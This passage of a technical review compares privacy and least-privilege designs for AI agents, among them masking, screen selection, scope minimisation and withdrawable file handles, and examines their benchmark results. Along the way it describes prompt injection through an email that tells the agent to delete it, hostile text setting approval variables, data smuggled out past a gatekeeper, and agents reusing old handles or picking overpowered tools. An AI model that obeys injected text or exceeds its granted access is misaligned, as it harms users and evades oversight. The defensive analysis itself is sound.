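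Li and colleagues weren't trying to limit disclosure, and a private system would have to change parts of their design. A catalogue with both coarse and fine operations can disclose everything the finest ones reveal, because nothing forces the planner to use the coarser ones. A skill can also reveal more than its final result. If it fails partway through, it returns a record of the steps so far, including intermediate results such as the path of a file it couldn't read. This record helps the planner recover, but the gatekeeper would have to filter it like any other result.

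### Letting the planner write a program

The planner can write a short program for the runtime to execute instead of choosing from a list of operations. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* recommends this mainly to save tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. Direct tool calls use more tokens because the tools' definitions usually fill part of the prompt and every intermediate result passes through the model.

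In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks an agent to copy a meeting transcript from Google Drive into a customer record in Salesforce. With direct tool calls, the transcript passes through the model twice, once when the model fetches it and again when the model writes it into the next call. For a two-hour meeting, this could add 50,000 tokens. With code execution, the model writes a few lines of code that fetch and store the transcript, and the text never enters the prompt. A program can also filter a spreadsheet of 10,000 rows and return only five.

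This approach gives the planner fine control but discloses only coarse information to the provider. In the security review, a program could go through the payment module line by line, as the planner could with `read_line`, check whether each refund function verifies who is asking, and send the provider only the number that don't.

By default, however, the model controls what data it receives. Anthropic points out that the model sees only what the program logs or returns, but the model writes the program and can make it print the whole file. Code execution therefore reduces incidental disclosure but does not limit how much the program can disclose. It also protects data from the provider only if the program runs on the user's side. Running it on the provider's machines would save just as many tokens, but the provider could receive all 10,000 rows.

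A gatekeeper could limit what a program returns by accepting only certain kinds of result, such as a count or a label from a fixed list. But the program could still encode a secret in those results. A 40-character key drawn from 64 possible characters contains 240 bits, which a program could return as one large number or as 240 yes-or-no answers. The gatekeeper therefore needs to limit both each answer and the total across answers, and to measure that total in bits, because a count of schema fields would not show how much information was returned.

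A planner also needs some information about the data to write a working program. For a spreadsheet, the column names may be enough. For the payment module, the planner would have to guess the programming language and how the developers name their refund functions. If the guess is wrong, the program fails or finds nothing, and the natural next step is to print a sample. Printing five rows of a customer table exposes far less data than printing 10,000, but it still reveals five customers' records.

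The published measurements are of token use. Anthropic gives an example in which token use falls from 150,000 to 2,000, or by 98.7%, because the model loads only the tool definitions it needs, but doesn't describe a test behind the figures. AIMultiple, an industry research site, compared the two approaches and found that code execution used 165,000 input tokens instead of 771,000, or 78.5% fewer. The model wrote about 2.2 times as much output because it had to produce the programs, so the total saving was 77.4%.

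These savings are weak evidence of better privacy. In AIMultiple's comparison, direct calling loaded about 15,400 tokens of tool definitions per call, while code execution needed about 3,300 tokens. Over fifty calls, those rates would add up to 770,000 and 165,000 tokens, almost exactly the reported totals. Nearly all of the saving therefore seems to come from tool definitions, which are rarely secret. A company would have to measure separately how much of its own data stopped reaching the model.

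As with the shell, a gatekeeper can't easily predict everything a new program will do. Anthropic warns that running such code requires a secure environment with sandboxing, resource limits and monitoring, an overhead that direct tool calls avoid.

Developers could reduce the risk by treating the programs as drafts of future operations. Anthropic notes that agents can save working code as reusable functions. A developer could review the function that counts unchecked refunds, give its result a fixed format, and add it to the catalogue. The planner could then request the count without permission to run arbitrary code, and the gatekeeper would have one more typed operation to check. This suits recurring work, such as a monthly security review. For a one-off question, reviewing the function might take longer than finding the answer by hand.

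## What does hiding values or showing only part of the context cost?

PLANTWIN replaces each file with a short form, so its planner never reads the original text. Many agents can't work that way, because their planners need much of the wording or layout to answer a customer's complaint or tap through a phone app. Designers can limit what the planner sees in two milder ways. *Substitution* keeps the text but replaces its sensitive values with placeholders. *Selection* sends only part of the text, unaltered.

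The two methods protect different information. If the runtime masks the amount in "Alice owes $1,000 in rent", the provider still learns that someone pays rent. Withholding the whole sentence prevents the provider from learning anything from it, but the provider sees all the values in any sentence that the runtime does send.

### Planning with placeholders

In the main example in *PAAC*, Alice has $1,234.00 in her bank account and wants to know what she will have left after paying her $1,000.00 rent. The local runtime sends the question with the amounts replaced by the typed placeholders BALANCE and RENT. The planner replies with `subtract(BALANCE, RENT)`. The runtime puts the real amounts back, runs the subtraction and gets $234.00. The planner doesn't need the amounts because the plan is the same for any balance and rent.

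Replacing real values with false numbers keeps the text natural, but the runtime may be unable to convert the planner's answer back. Suppose the runtime changes the balance from $1,234 to $1,500 and the rent from $1,000 to $980. The planner can subtract these itself, without calling the tool, and answer $520. The runtime has a record of what 1,500 and 980 replaced, but no entry for 520, so it can't convert that to the correct answer, $234. Placeholders avoid this problem because the planner can't calculate with them and has to call the tool.

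*PAAC* compares masking numbers with altering them on 100 school maths problems, with Gemini 3 Flash as the planner. A conventional detector found the numbers in both cases. The planner solved 86.0% of the problems when the runtime masked the numbers, and between 61.7% and 70.0% when it altered them, depending on the amount of alteration.

Even that result needed two workarounds. The runtime ran every tool twice, once on the false numbers to keep the conversation consistent and once on the real ones to get the answer. The planner's prompt also included a warning that the numbers were false and should be passed to tools unchanged. Accuracy fell to between 1.3% and 3.3% without the second run, and was between 33.7% and 38.3% without the warning.

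### Deciding what to mask

PAAC runs a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the user's device to find sensitive values. The user writes a policy as a checklist in ordinary language, which can include categories that standard detectors lack, such as order numbers. The local model reads the request and proposes a placeholder for each value the policy covers, along with a masked version of the text.

Small models make mistakes when they rewrite text, so ordinary software checks the proposal. It swaps the real values back in and compares the result with the original. If they match, it accepts every pair; otherwise, it keeps only the pairs whose values occur in the text. The accepted pairs go into a *registry*, a table on the device that can grow but never shrink. From then on, a search-and-replace routine masks and unmasks values, and the runtime can execute the planner's tool calls without using the local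 model to interpret them.

The same small model also acts as a judge. After a tool runs, the judge reads the result, checks whether the step worked and writes a short summary. The runtime masks the summary and sends it to the planner, while the full result stays on the device. The task ends when the planner and the judge both mark it as finished, and the local model then writes the answer with the real values.

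This check catches garbled text but not omissions. If the local model overlooks a password, the text still converts back perfectly, and the password goes to the provider. *PAAC* expresses the limit as an inequality:

average number of values leaked ≥ (1 − r) × average number of sensitive values

Here r is the share of sensitive values that the detector finds. If r is 0.9 and a request contains ten sensitive values, the detector misses one on average, and that value leaks even if the runtime hides the other nine perfectly.

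On 1,000 texts in which people had marked the personal information, PAAC left 9.7% of it visible, less than any of the detectors it was compared with. It missed 23.4% of credentials, while the other detectors missed at least 60%. Denying access to the whole of a file like `.env` is still safer than sending it through a filter that misses almost one credential in four.

The local model can also mask too much. In one published example, the task is to find the highest number of bird species on camera at once in a video. By the end, the registry lists "bird", "camera", "highest" and "on" as numbers. Since the registry never drops an entry, later text containing those words would reach the planner with NUMBER placeholders in their place. *PAAC* accepts such errors because a system can recover from a clumsy plan but not from a leaked value. That priority is reasonable, but how much privacy protection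 hurts planning then depends partly on how good the local model is.

Masking also hides values only from the planner. When the planner requests a web search, the runtime fills in the real terms, and the search company receives them. The company sees one query without the surrounding conversation, but some users would not want to share even that.

### What stricter masking costs

PAAC's main tests use three benchmarks. Two come from τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and for a shop, with a fixed set of tools and a written company policy. The third, GAIA, has open-ended questions that call for web searches, files and calculations. In the basic version of PAAC, which uses a common method called ReAct, the planner reasons, takes an action, looks at the outcome and repeats. Its accuracy, averaged over three runs, fell as the policy became stricter:

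| Benchmark | No masking | Private records or files | Names, dates and other identifiers as well | Strictest policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50 tasks) | 84.7% | 79.3% | 64.7% | 64.0% |
| Retail (115 tasks) | 89.8% | 87.7% | 69.3% | 58.5% |
| GAIA (20 tasks) | 58.3% | 45.0% | 23.3% | 31.7% |

The strictest policy also masks prices and products on Airline and Retail, and web addresses and search results on GAIA. Under this policy, PAAC lost about a quarter of its accuracy on Airline, a third on Retail and nearly half on GAIA, compared with no masking.

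One of *PAAC*'s main findings, that "accuracy and token cost remain stable as privacy policies tighten", holds for only one version on one benchmark. That version, Parallel-PS, splits a task into parts and works on several of them at once. On GAIA, it scored 60.0% both without masking and under the strictest policy, and it never fell below 58.3% in between. But this result comes from only 20 tasks, and the same version fell from 90.0% to 56.7% on Airline and from 90.1% to 57.9% on Retail. A company that runs a customer service agent should expect something closer to the Airline and Retail results.

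*PAAC* offers a plausible reason for the difference. Company rules often make the next step depend on a value. Suppose an airline refunds a ticket only if the customer bought it within the past day. If the planner receives only DATE_1 and DATE_2, it can't calculate the time between them to decide whether to issue the refund. A tool could compare the dates, but the tools in these benchmarks are fixed, and the planner receives the real values only if the masking fails. In the bank example, by contrast, the amounts affect the answer but not the plan.

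A designer could reduce this loss by adding an operation that compares two hidden values. The runtime would report to the planner that DATE_1 falls within a day of DATE_2, which reveals far less than the dates themselves. This may be fairly easy for a company with written rules, because the rules already specify which comparisons matter.

Even under its strictest policy, PAAC leaked 15.7% of private values on Airline, 16.2% on Retail and 20.0% on GAIA. Three large models listed the private values in each request, and software counted how many appeared word for word in what the planner received. On Airline, leakage was only 5.6% under the next-strictest policy. The strictest policy hides more values in total, but it adds categories that the local model finds harder to spot, so a larger share of the longer list gets through.

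The measure also gives an odd result when nothing is masked. The reported leakage is zero even though the provider receives everything, because no policy is active and so nothing counts as private.

### Separating the design from the masking

Those accuracy figures compare PAAC with itself. A company would want to compare it with the agent it already has, and that comparison mixes the cost of masking with the effect of dividing the work between two models:

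| Benchmark | Ordinary cloud agent, no masking | PAAC, no masking | PAAC, strictest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 88.7% | 84.7% | 64.0% |
| Retail | 59.6% | 89.8% | 58.5% |
| GAIA | 48.3% | 58.3% | 31.7% |

On Retail, PAAC under the strictest policy scored almost the same as an ordinary agent with no protection, because its new design added 30 points and its masking removed 31. The company could have kept the gain by adopting the design without the masking, so the loss from masking is the full 31 points rather than the small difference between the two agents' scores.

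*PAAC* states that the design alone beats the ordinary agent on all three benchmarks. On Airline, the Parallel-PS variant scored 90.0% against the ordinary agent's 88.7%, but the other three variants scored lower than the ordinary agent. The paper credits the gain to the judge, whose summaries keep the planner's prompt short.

The size of the Retail gain is also uncertain. In a smaller test, apparently on 20 tasks, the ReAct version scored 50.0% on Retail without masking, and 75.0% when each component rechecked its own output. If the 89.8% in the main results is right, a random sample of 20 tasks would almost never score as low as 50.0%, so the setup must have differed in some other way.

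The design also adds work on the user's machine. On an Apple M4 Pro laptop chip, the local model took about 47 seconds per Airline task, including nearly 30 seconds to mask the first request, which contained the customer's full record.

### Rewriting, altering and pattern matching

*PAAC* compares its approach with three others. PAPILLON has a local model paraphrase the whole request. PRISM detects sensitive values and replaces them at random, in a way meant to give a mathematical privacy guarantee. The simplest alternative is an ordinary cloud agent with pattern-based masking. Under the strictest policy, they performed as follows, with accuracy first and leakage second:

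| Method | Airline | Retail | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAAC (ReAct) | 64.0% / 15.7% | 58.5% / 16.2% | 31.7% / 20.0% |
| Pattern-based masking | 66.7% / 49.9% | 28.4% / 51.5% | 23.3% / 15.1% |
| PAPILLON | 54.7% / 94.4% | 39.8% / 95.5% | 35.0% / 86.7% |
| PRISM | 48.0% / 56.4% | 10.5% / 55.3% | 16.7% / 47.0% |

PAAC has the best combination of accuracy and low leakage on Retail by a wide margin. On Airline, pattern-based masking was slightly more accurate than PAAC but leaked about three times as much. On GAIA, where more of the private values have standard forms, pattern-based masking leaked less than PAAC.

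When a local model paraphrases a prompt, it often changes almost nothing, which explains why PAPILLON leaked most of the values. When it does remove the values, it can also remove what the planner needs. In one example, a maths problem about a house costing $80,000 became a problem about a house costing "a certain amount", which left no price for a tool call to refer to. PRISM's random replacements can even change the kind of value, as in its version of the same problem, where the buyer pays "$admin@clinic.net" for the house.

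The comparison is somewhat unfair to both systems because neither was designed for agents that take many steps, and PAAC adapted them to use tools. On Airline they scored only 56.0% and 76.0% with masking off, so part of their low accuracy comes from how they divide the work. The results are decent evidence against using these adapted versions in an agent, but much weaker evidence of how well PAPILLON or PRISM handles a single question.

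### Sending one part of the screen at a time

Placeholders don't help much when most of the text is irrelevant. A phone agent needs only the search bar to start a web search, but an ordinary one uploads the whole page, including the user's browsing history. *CORE* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tries to send the planner only the part of the screen needed for the next tap.

Android describes a screen as a tree, in which containers hold smaller containers and finally buttons and text fields. CORE starts from the top of the tree and goes down until the screen divides into at least three blocks. It then takes four steps:

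1. A local model looks at each block and suggests what the agent might do there.
2. The cloud planner reads the suggestions, without seeing the blocks, and picks or writes the next sub-task.
3. The local model ranks the blocks by how useful each seems for that sub-task.
4. The runtime sends the top block. The planner either chooses an action or asks for the next block, and it keeps the earlier ones in view.

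If a user wants to change a contact's phone number, for example, the planner might receive the phone number field but not the contact's email address or birthday.

Fan and colleagues tested CORE on 143 tasks from DroidTask, which covers simple apps such as a calendar and a clock, and 98 from AndroidLab, which has more complex ones. GPT-4o was the cloud planner throughout:

| Local model | DroidTask: tasks completed | DroidTask: fewer elements sent | AndroidLab: tasks completed | AndroidLab: fewer elements sent |
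|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full screen sent) | 74.13% | 0% | 44.90% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.23% | 55.60% | 37.76% | 34.96% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 61.54% | 41.89% | 41.84% | 29.97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.65% | 40.56% | 34.69% | 31.65% |

The headline results are a 55.6% reduction with a 4.9-point drop in success (seven tasks) on DroidTask, and a 29.97% reduction with a 3.06-point drop (three tasks) on AndroidLab. These results come from different local models, Gemma on DroidTask and Qwen on AndroidLab, but a user has to install one model before knowing which tasks will come up. With Gemma, success drops by 4.9 points on DroidTask and 7.1 on AndroidLab. With Qwen, the drops are 12.6 and 3.1 points.

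These losses are small compared with those from running everything locally. Without the cloud planner, Gemma completed only 32.87% of the DroidTask tasks, and Qwen completed 14.69%.

### What the exposure figure leaves out

Fan and colleagues counted exposure only at steps where CORE and the ordinary agent saw the same screen and chose the same action. The comparison is fair for those steps, but it omits every step where the narrower view led CORE to act differently. If CORE taps the wrong button, it may have to upload parts of several extra screens before it recovers, and the count excludes those uploads. The reduction over a whole task could therefore be smaller than 55.6%.

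A test of CORE's components shows how the matching can distort the figure. In one version, the planner received only the top block and couldn't ask for more. If both versions rank the blocks the same way, this one can't send more of a given screen than the full system does. Yet its measured reduction was 52.57%, lower than the full system's 55.60%. Most likely, the two versions made different choices, so the calculation covered a different set of steps for each.

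The figure also covers only screen elements, not the local model's suggestions, which the planner receives for every block, including blocks it never sees. Fan and colleagues want these suggestions to give the planner a rough idea of the page, and they instruct the local model not to mention specific elements. But a suggestion such as "reply to the clinic's message" would reveal to the provider something about a conversation the runtime had withheld.

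CORE reduces the amount of sensitive content uploaded, but unevenly. Another language model labelled the sensitive elements in what each system uploaded, and CORE cut their number from 969 to 286 on DroidTask and from 963 to 589 on AndroidLab. On AndroidLab, it removed 61.87% of the elements about location and schedule but only 11.76% of those about finance and security. Selection can't hide much when the task itself concerns the sensitive material. For example, an agent that makes a payment needs the block with the payment details.

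### Why the planner needs to ask for more

The one-block version completed only 36.36% of the DroidTask tasks, compared with 69.23% for the full system, and by CORE's measure it reduced exposure slightly less. Being able to ask for another block accounts for almost half of CORE's success. Success also fell, to 53.15%, when each new block replaced the previous one instead of being added to it.

When the runtime sent the blocks in random order, the planner still received 35.87% fewer elements because it could stop as soon as it had enough. This was nearly two thirds of the full system's reduction. But the success rate fell to 51.75%, probably because the planner sometimes acted on a misleading block before the right one arrived.

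The planner therefore has considerable control over what it sees. It can keep requesting blocks until it has the entire screen, and CORE sets no limit like PLANTWIN's disclosure budget. If the provider follows the protocol, the planner will usually stop early, but a more cautious model might request an extra block whenever it is slightly uncertain, which would reduce the saving. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current planner could strike quite a different balance between guessing and requesting more.

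Selection doesn't necessarily save time or money. CORE took about one and a half times as long as the ordinary agent, because the local model had to examine every block. CORE also used 10% to 15% more cloud tokens on DroidTask and about the same number on AndroidLab, where the screens are more crowded.

### Sending only what the request needs

PrivScope, the system that Seeam and colleagues built for medical booking, combines selection with a form of substitution. It replaces the details that the planner needs with vaguer ones instead of placeholders.

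Suppose a user with a toothache asks for an appointment. The local runtime might add the user's home address, insurance number, calendar and previous dentist to the request. PrivScope first moves names, phone numbers, insurance numbers and payment details into a private table. A local model then decides which of the remaining details could help the planner find a clinic. Details the user has just typed only have to be useful, but details from earlier tasks stay on the device unless the request clearly depends on them, as when the user asks for the same dentist as last time. PrivScope also withholds anything whose source it can't trace.

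It then makes the remaining details as vague as the task allows. A location can be given as a region, city, neighbourhood or exact address. "Tooth pain" can become "dental concern" or just "health concern". Seeam and colleagues choose the level of detail in advance, starting with the vaguest and adding detail until the planner returns something usable. The planner suggests clinics for the general area, and the runtime uses the exact address and calendar to choose among them. This avoids PAAC's problem with company rules, because the step that depends on exact values happens on the device.

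Seeam and colleagues tested PrivScope on 100 synthetic requests, made from 50 sets of details with two wordings each. They compared it with the unfiltered message, with Microsoft's Presidio and with a local model told to rewrite the message with privacy in mind. The table gives an attacker's score for recovering private details, followed by task success with three cloud models:

| Method | Attacker's score | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
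|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 64.3% | 87% | 9% | 89% |
| PrivScope | 23.1% | 82% | 17% | 84% |
| Presidio | 29.3% | 73% | 1% | 63% |
| Rewriting | 39.6% | 86% | 6% | 85% |

PrivScope lowered task success by 5 percentage points with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini. Rewriting lowered it less but also protected the user less. Claude's results are hard to use because it often gave general advice instead of naming clinics, even when it received the full message. Its success rate rose from 9% to 17% with filtering, but that is a difference of eight tasks and doesn't show that filtering helps.

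Task success is a fairly lenient measure. Three language models voted on whether a response contained something the user could act on, so a list of clinics could pass without including the best one. Seeam and colleagues also measured how many of the clinics suggested for the unfiltered message still appeared after filtering. With PrivScope, 54.1% still appeared for GPT-4o-mini, 24.7% for Claude and 69.6% for Gemini. Some of the missing clinics may have been better choices, but some of the change may be ordinary variation, because a model can suggest different clinics when it receives the same message twice. The experiment doesn't show how much two unfiltered lists would overlap.

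The attacker's score, which Seeam and colleagues call re-identification risk, measures how well a language model guessed the user's private details from the filtered message. A second model gave full marks for an exact guess and half marks for a partial one. A score of 23.1% therefore doesn't mean that the attacker identified 23.1% of the users. An attacker could guess many details without knowing whose they are, or could identify someone from a combination of a few details.

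PrivScope also lets many sensitive facts through. The filtered message revealed at least one sensitive fact in 88% of the tasks, compared with 96% without a filter. The average share of sensitive facts revealed fell from 81.2% to 56.0%. Much of the remaining disclosure probably comes from the test itself, since every request had to include its sensitive details word for word, and a booking service needs some of them. But 92% of the messages also revealed at least one fact from the stored profile or an earlier task. PrivScope blocked all the profile facts, so these must have come from earlier tasks. They made up only about 3% of the stored facts on average, but the filter was supposed to remove them.

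### Showing a database's columns but not its rows

A database lets a designer divide the view more cleanly, because the *schema* lists the tables, their columns and the type of data in each, while the rows hold the data itself. The runtime can send the planner only the schema, run the query that the planner writes and show the result directly to the user, so the provider receives no rows.

This arrangement suits the airline's refund rule much better than placeholders do. The planner can write a query that selects tickets bought within the past day, and the database compares the dates, so the planner doesn't need the dates themselves. Query languages include comparisons and sums, which PAAC's planner could make only through a suitable tool.

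A planner that can't see a database's values may write the wrong query because it doesn't know how the company records its data. Suppose a manager asks how many customers in California cancelled last month. The schema shows a column called `state`, so the planner writes a query that filters for "California", but the rows contain "CA". The query runs without an error and returns zero. A few sample rows would have shown the abbreviation. Without them, the planner has no sign that the query is wrong, and the manager may accept the answer.

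A runtime can prevent many such errors by publishing the permitted values for columns that have only a few, such as states or order statuses. It should withhold the values in columns such as names or diagnoses. If the manager asks about a particular customer, the runtime also has to replace the name in the question with a placeholder and restore it in the query.

PAAC, CORE and PrivScope didn't test a schema-only view, so their results can't be used to estimate how often a company's planner would make the California mistake. The rate depends heavily on the database. Hiding values might do little harm in a database with clear column names and consistent codes, but an old one with columns called `flag2` and `type_cd` could be almost unusable without sample rows.

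### Why the percentages can't be ranked

It would be natural to line up the results and look for the best bargain. CORE gave up 4.9 points of success for a 55.6% reduction, PrivScope gave up 5 points to cut an attacker's score by almost two thirds, and PAAC gave up 31 points on Retail and still leaked 16.2%. But each study measured something different:

| | What counts as exposure | What counts as success | Cloud planner |
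|---|---|---|---|
| PAAC | Listed private values that appear word for word | Correct completion of benchmark tasks | Gemini 3 Flash |
| CORE | Screen elements sent, at matching steps | Required actions taken or required elements reached | GPT-4o |
| PrivScope | Private details that another model can guess | Model judges find the response usable | Three smaller models |

The choice of measure matters even within one study. On the same 100 requests, PrivScope's leakage could be reported as 0% (facts from the stored profile), 23.1% (the attacker's score), 56.0% (the average share of facts revealed) or 88% (tasks that revealed anything). A rival system with a leakage rate of 16% might be better or worse than PrivScope, depending on which of these measures its own most resembles.

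The tasks also differ in how much the planner needs to know. Finding a clinic takes a rough location and a type of care, so PrivScope can blur almost everything else. Applying a shop's return policy may require the exact item, price and date. PAAC's larger losses could therefore come more from harder tasks than from a worse method, and PrivScope might lose just as much if it had to blur the prices in a retail complaint.

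A fair comparison would run the methods on the same tasks with the same planner, and let the same attacker read everything each method sent. It would also measure whole runs, including the extra steps that follow a mistake. Until someone does this, the most useful comparisons are within a single study, such as PAAC with and without masking, or CORE with one block and with as many as it needs.

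## How can access be matched to the task and withdrawn?

A fixed catalogue of operations suits work that never changes. But a developer may want a security review in the morning and the refund function repaired in the afternoon. The planner needs to edit files for the repair but not for the review, so a fixed catalogue either permits unnecessary edits during the review or prevents the repair.

Several systems try to avoid this choice by working out what access a task needs, checking each request outside the model, and in some cases withdrawing access afterwards.

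### Permissions worked out from a plan

Suppose Alice asks an agent to check her email and add any events to her calendar. The agent needs to read messages and create calendar entries, but not to delete anything. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that works out such permissions automatically and sits between the agent and the services it uses.

MiniScope relies on OAuth, the standard behind the screens where users decide whether an app may use their Google account. A service that uses OAuth defines *scopes*, each of which allows certain calls. MiniScope uses the service's public documentation to reconstruct a hierarchy of scopes, in which one scope ranks above another if it allows all the same calls and more.

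The agent submits a plan listing the calls it intends to make. A solver then finds the set of scopes that covers every call with the lowest total weight, where a scope's weight is the number of calls it allows. Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately can result in requesting too much. If only scope A allows the first call, but both A and a smaller scope B allow the second, that method would request both scopes even though A is enough. Such overlaps are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 calls can be authorised through more than one branch of the scope hierarchy.

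If Alice hasn't already granted the scopes, MiniScope prompts her to refuse them or allow them once, for this session, or always. It then checks every call against the scopes she granted and attaches her real credentials only to calls that pass, so the agent never holds the credentials.

MiniScope judges whether a set of scopes is "minimal" by counting the calls they allow, which ignores how much data each call can reach. One Google scope covers only public calendar events and another covers events in general, but the first allows more types of call, so MiniScope ranks it as broader. For a call that both allow, the solver would choose the scope that exposes more of Alice's calendar. The count also includes a call twice if two chosen scopes both allow it, so the solver can pick one broad scope over two narrow ones that allow fewer distinct calls in total. Developers can substitute a different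 measure, which would fix both problems if they found a good one.

The permissions are also minimal only for the plan, which an untrusted model wrote. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and the solver correctly determines that the new plan needs full access to Gmail. Only the user can notice that they didn't ask for the deletion. MiniScope aborts the task when the permission is missing, so the reply isn't sent either.

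Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on about 2,600 requests that a language model wrote for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. They also asked language models to choose the scopes. Three commercial models matched the answer from MiniScope's solver 70% to 83% of the time, and two open models matched it 20% to 34% of the time. MiniScope scores 100% on this measure by definition, because its own solver's answers are treated as correct. It added little delay, with the average time for tasks that span several services rising from 4.91 to 5.23 seconds, not counting the time a user takes to respond.

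The evaluation covers permissions, speed and interruptions. It doesn't count the tasks that fail because a user refuses a scope the agent needed, so the effect of wrong denials is unknown.

Scopes are also too coarse for some rules. The usual Slack permission lets an agent message anyone in the workspace, even if the task concerns a single channel. A policy language can restrict the agent to that channel. Progent, a system from 2025, expresses permissions as policies on tool calls and enforces them outside the model. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) reports that Progent can narrow an agent's policy automatically but needs approval to expand it. Requiring approval only for expansion makes sense because a policy that is too broad can let an agent do damage, while one that is too narrow stalls the task.

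Policies are hard to write. Zhu and colleagues argue that writing correct ones requires security expertise, and that rules fixed in advance often don't fit what an agent ends up needing to do. A company could have a language model write the rules, but then its protection would again depend on a model's judgement.

### Showing a risky tool only when the next step needs it

Iyer and Babu derive access from the goal instead of the agent's plan. Someone first writes a contract for each tool, which states what must be true before the tool runs, what it makes true, how risky it is and what authorisation it needs. At each step, their software searches for a sequence of tools that leads from the current state to the goal, and it shows the planner only the tools that come next. It prefers the sequence with the lowest score:

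score = number of steps + λ × total risk

Reading has a risk of 0, a reversible change has a risk of 1, and an irreversible or external action, such as deleting a file or sending an email, has a risk of 4. The operator sets λ (lambda) higher to make the system more cautious. Suppose either one deletion or four harmless steps would reach the goal, and the lower score is preferred. With λ at 0.5, the deletion scores 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, which is lower than the harmless route's 4. With λ at 2, the deletion scores 9, so the harmless route is preferred.

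The software hides a risky tool, even one on the chosen route, until it has the authorisation that the tool's contract requires. For example, to answer Dana's email about the budget, the agent has to search for the email, read it, draft a reply and send it. The planner sees `send_email` only after a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. If the confirmation is missing, the software shows the planner a tool that can supply it. If no such tool exists, the software shows no risky tool and asks for help.

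The benchmark has 100 simulated tools and 182 tasks. With λ at 2, a scripted agent completed every task. With λ at 0.5, which sounds more permissive, it failed about 20 tasks, half of those that needed authorisation. These tasks were wrongly denied because the lower setting made the search favour a dangerous shortcut, which the authorisation check then blocked, and the agent never saw the longer route.

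In a separate test with seven hosted models, a filter that showed only the next useful tools used an average of 2,101 tokens per task. Adding the risk rules raised this by about 17%, to 2,456. Showing all 100 tools at every step would use far more tokens than either.

The lack of wrong denials at the default setting is weak evidence about real systems. Iyer and Babu wrote both the tools and the contracts, so the contracts matched the tools perfectly. In a real system, a contract that omitted one of a tool's effects could hide that tool when the task required it, and the planner would have no information that the tool existed.

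An authorisation can also be a weak check. In the benchmark, reading an email sets the variable that approves its deletion. The method depends on who can set these variables. When Iyer and Babu let hostile text set them, the success rate of simulated attacks rose from zero to 25%, the same as without the risk rules.

### Taking access back during a task

A coding task can run for hours, while the planner needs a given file for only a few minutes. Santos-Grueiro calls access that outlasts its purpose *lingering authority*. PORTICO, the gatekeeper built on runtime-side handles, removes such access.

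In the main example, an agent has to add an optional timeout (a limit on how long a program waits) to `src/api.py` and carry it through to `src/serialization.py`. A written contract lists the files available from the start, the extra files the planner may request, and the events that end each grant of access.

| Step | What the planner does | What PORTICO does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starts the task | Offers the API file, its test file and the test command |
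| 1 | Tries to read `notes/packaging.md` | Refuses, because no rule in the contract covers it |
| 2 | Requests access to the serialization file | Grants it and adds handles to the next turn's options |
| 3 | Reads and edits the file | Allows both |
| 4 | Runs the tests, which pass | Withdraws the handles |
| 5 | Tries an old handle again | Refuses |

The planner can request anything by name, but it can read or write only through a live handle. The request in step 2 therefore doesn't open the file but, if successful, gives the planner a handle for the next turn. A request can only select a rule already in the contract, so even a persuasive one would not open the packaging notes.

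PORTICO ends a grant only on evidence that the planner can't produce by writing text, such as a test run that PORTICO itself launched or a person's decision to revoke. If the planner writes that a subgoal is complete, PORTICO logs the claim and does nothing else. After a grant ends, the planner can't reopen it with another request alone. Reopening it requires a new trusted event, such as the start of another phase.

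Santos-Grueiro tested PORTICO mainly with Qwen3-Coder 30B, an open model. One set of 37 small coding tasks often required files beyond the initial ones. The model attempted each task five times:

| Access | Runs completed | Runs within the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 92% |
| Fixed list of tools and paths | 97% | 92% |
| PORTICO, initial access only | 21% | 100% |
| PORTICO, with grants and withdrawal | 87% | 100% |

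PORTICO blocks actions based on the same contract that the scorer uses to count violations, which makes the 100% figures less impressive. The completion figures are more informative. Fixed minimal access made most of these tasks impossible, and letting access expand on request recovered most of the loss. PORTICO still completed 19 fewer of the 185 runs than the fixed list did. Santos-Grueiro traces the failures to grants that were too narrow, missing options in the contracts, overly cautious blocking and an unreliable planner.

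To isolate the effect of withdrawal, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same grants but never ended them. Both completed all ten runs of a test in which the agent tried to reread a file after its grant should have ended. PORTICO refused all ten attempts, and the other version allowed all ten. In six further cases, the agent tried to write to a file using an old handle. PORTICO blocked all six writes, and the other version allowed them. These tests confirm that the mechanism works as designed, but they don't measure how often a planner would misuse leftover access, because they set up the attempts on purpose.

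Since withdrawal can't recall text that the provider already has, it matters much more for writing, deleting and sending than for reading.

Withdrawing access can also keep the planner from completing a task if the contract ends a grant too early. On 14 tasks in real Python projects such as Flask and Requests, the planner completed all 14 under every form of access, and no run broke its contract even with full access, so PORTICO had no violations to prevent. But in 42 further combinations of contract and model setup, the planner completed only 31 with PORTICO, compared with all 42 with the version without withdrawal. Some grants ended before the planner had finished, some contracts gave it no way to regain access, and sometimes the planner didn't ask for access again. Developers often return to a file after its tests pass, so withdrawing access at that point, though natural, can be too early.

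Santos-Grueiro also checked whether hiding unavailable options stops the planner from trying them. Under the same rules, PORTICO blocked 84 of the planner's requests with a broad menu and 67 with a narrow one. In another set of tasks, it blocked fewer with the broad menu, 39 compared with 48. No forbidden action got through with either menu, so hiding options has to be justified on other grounds.

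### Does a planner choose the weaker tool?

All of these systems leave the planner some choice, and two permitted tools can differ greatly in power. Suppose a university asks an agent to enrol a student in a biology course. One tool would enrol her by submitting the enrolment through her adviser, and another by forcing the entry past the usual checks.

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested how agents choose between standard and more powerful tools in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offers three tools of each kind, and any of the six can complete the task alone. The first call to each standard tool fails with a temporary error, such as an unreachable service, but a second call would succeed. The agent has five turns, and a run counts as *over-privileged* if the agent uses a powerful tool before trying all three standard ones.

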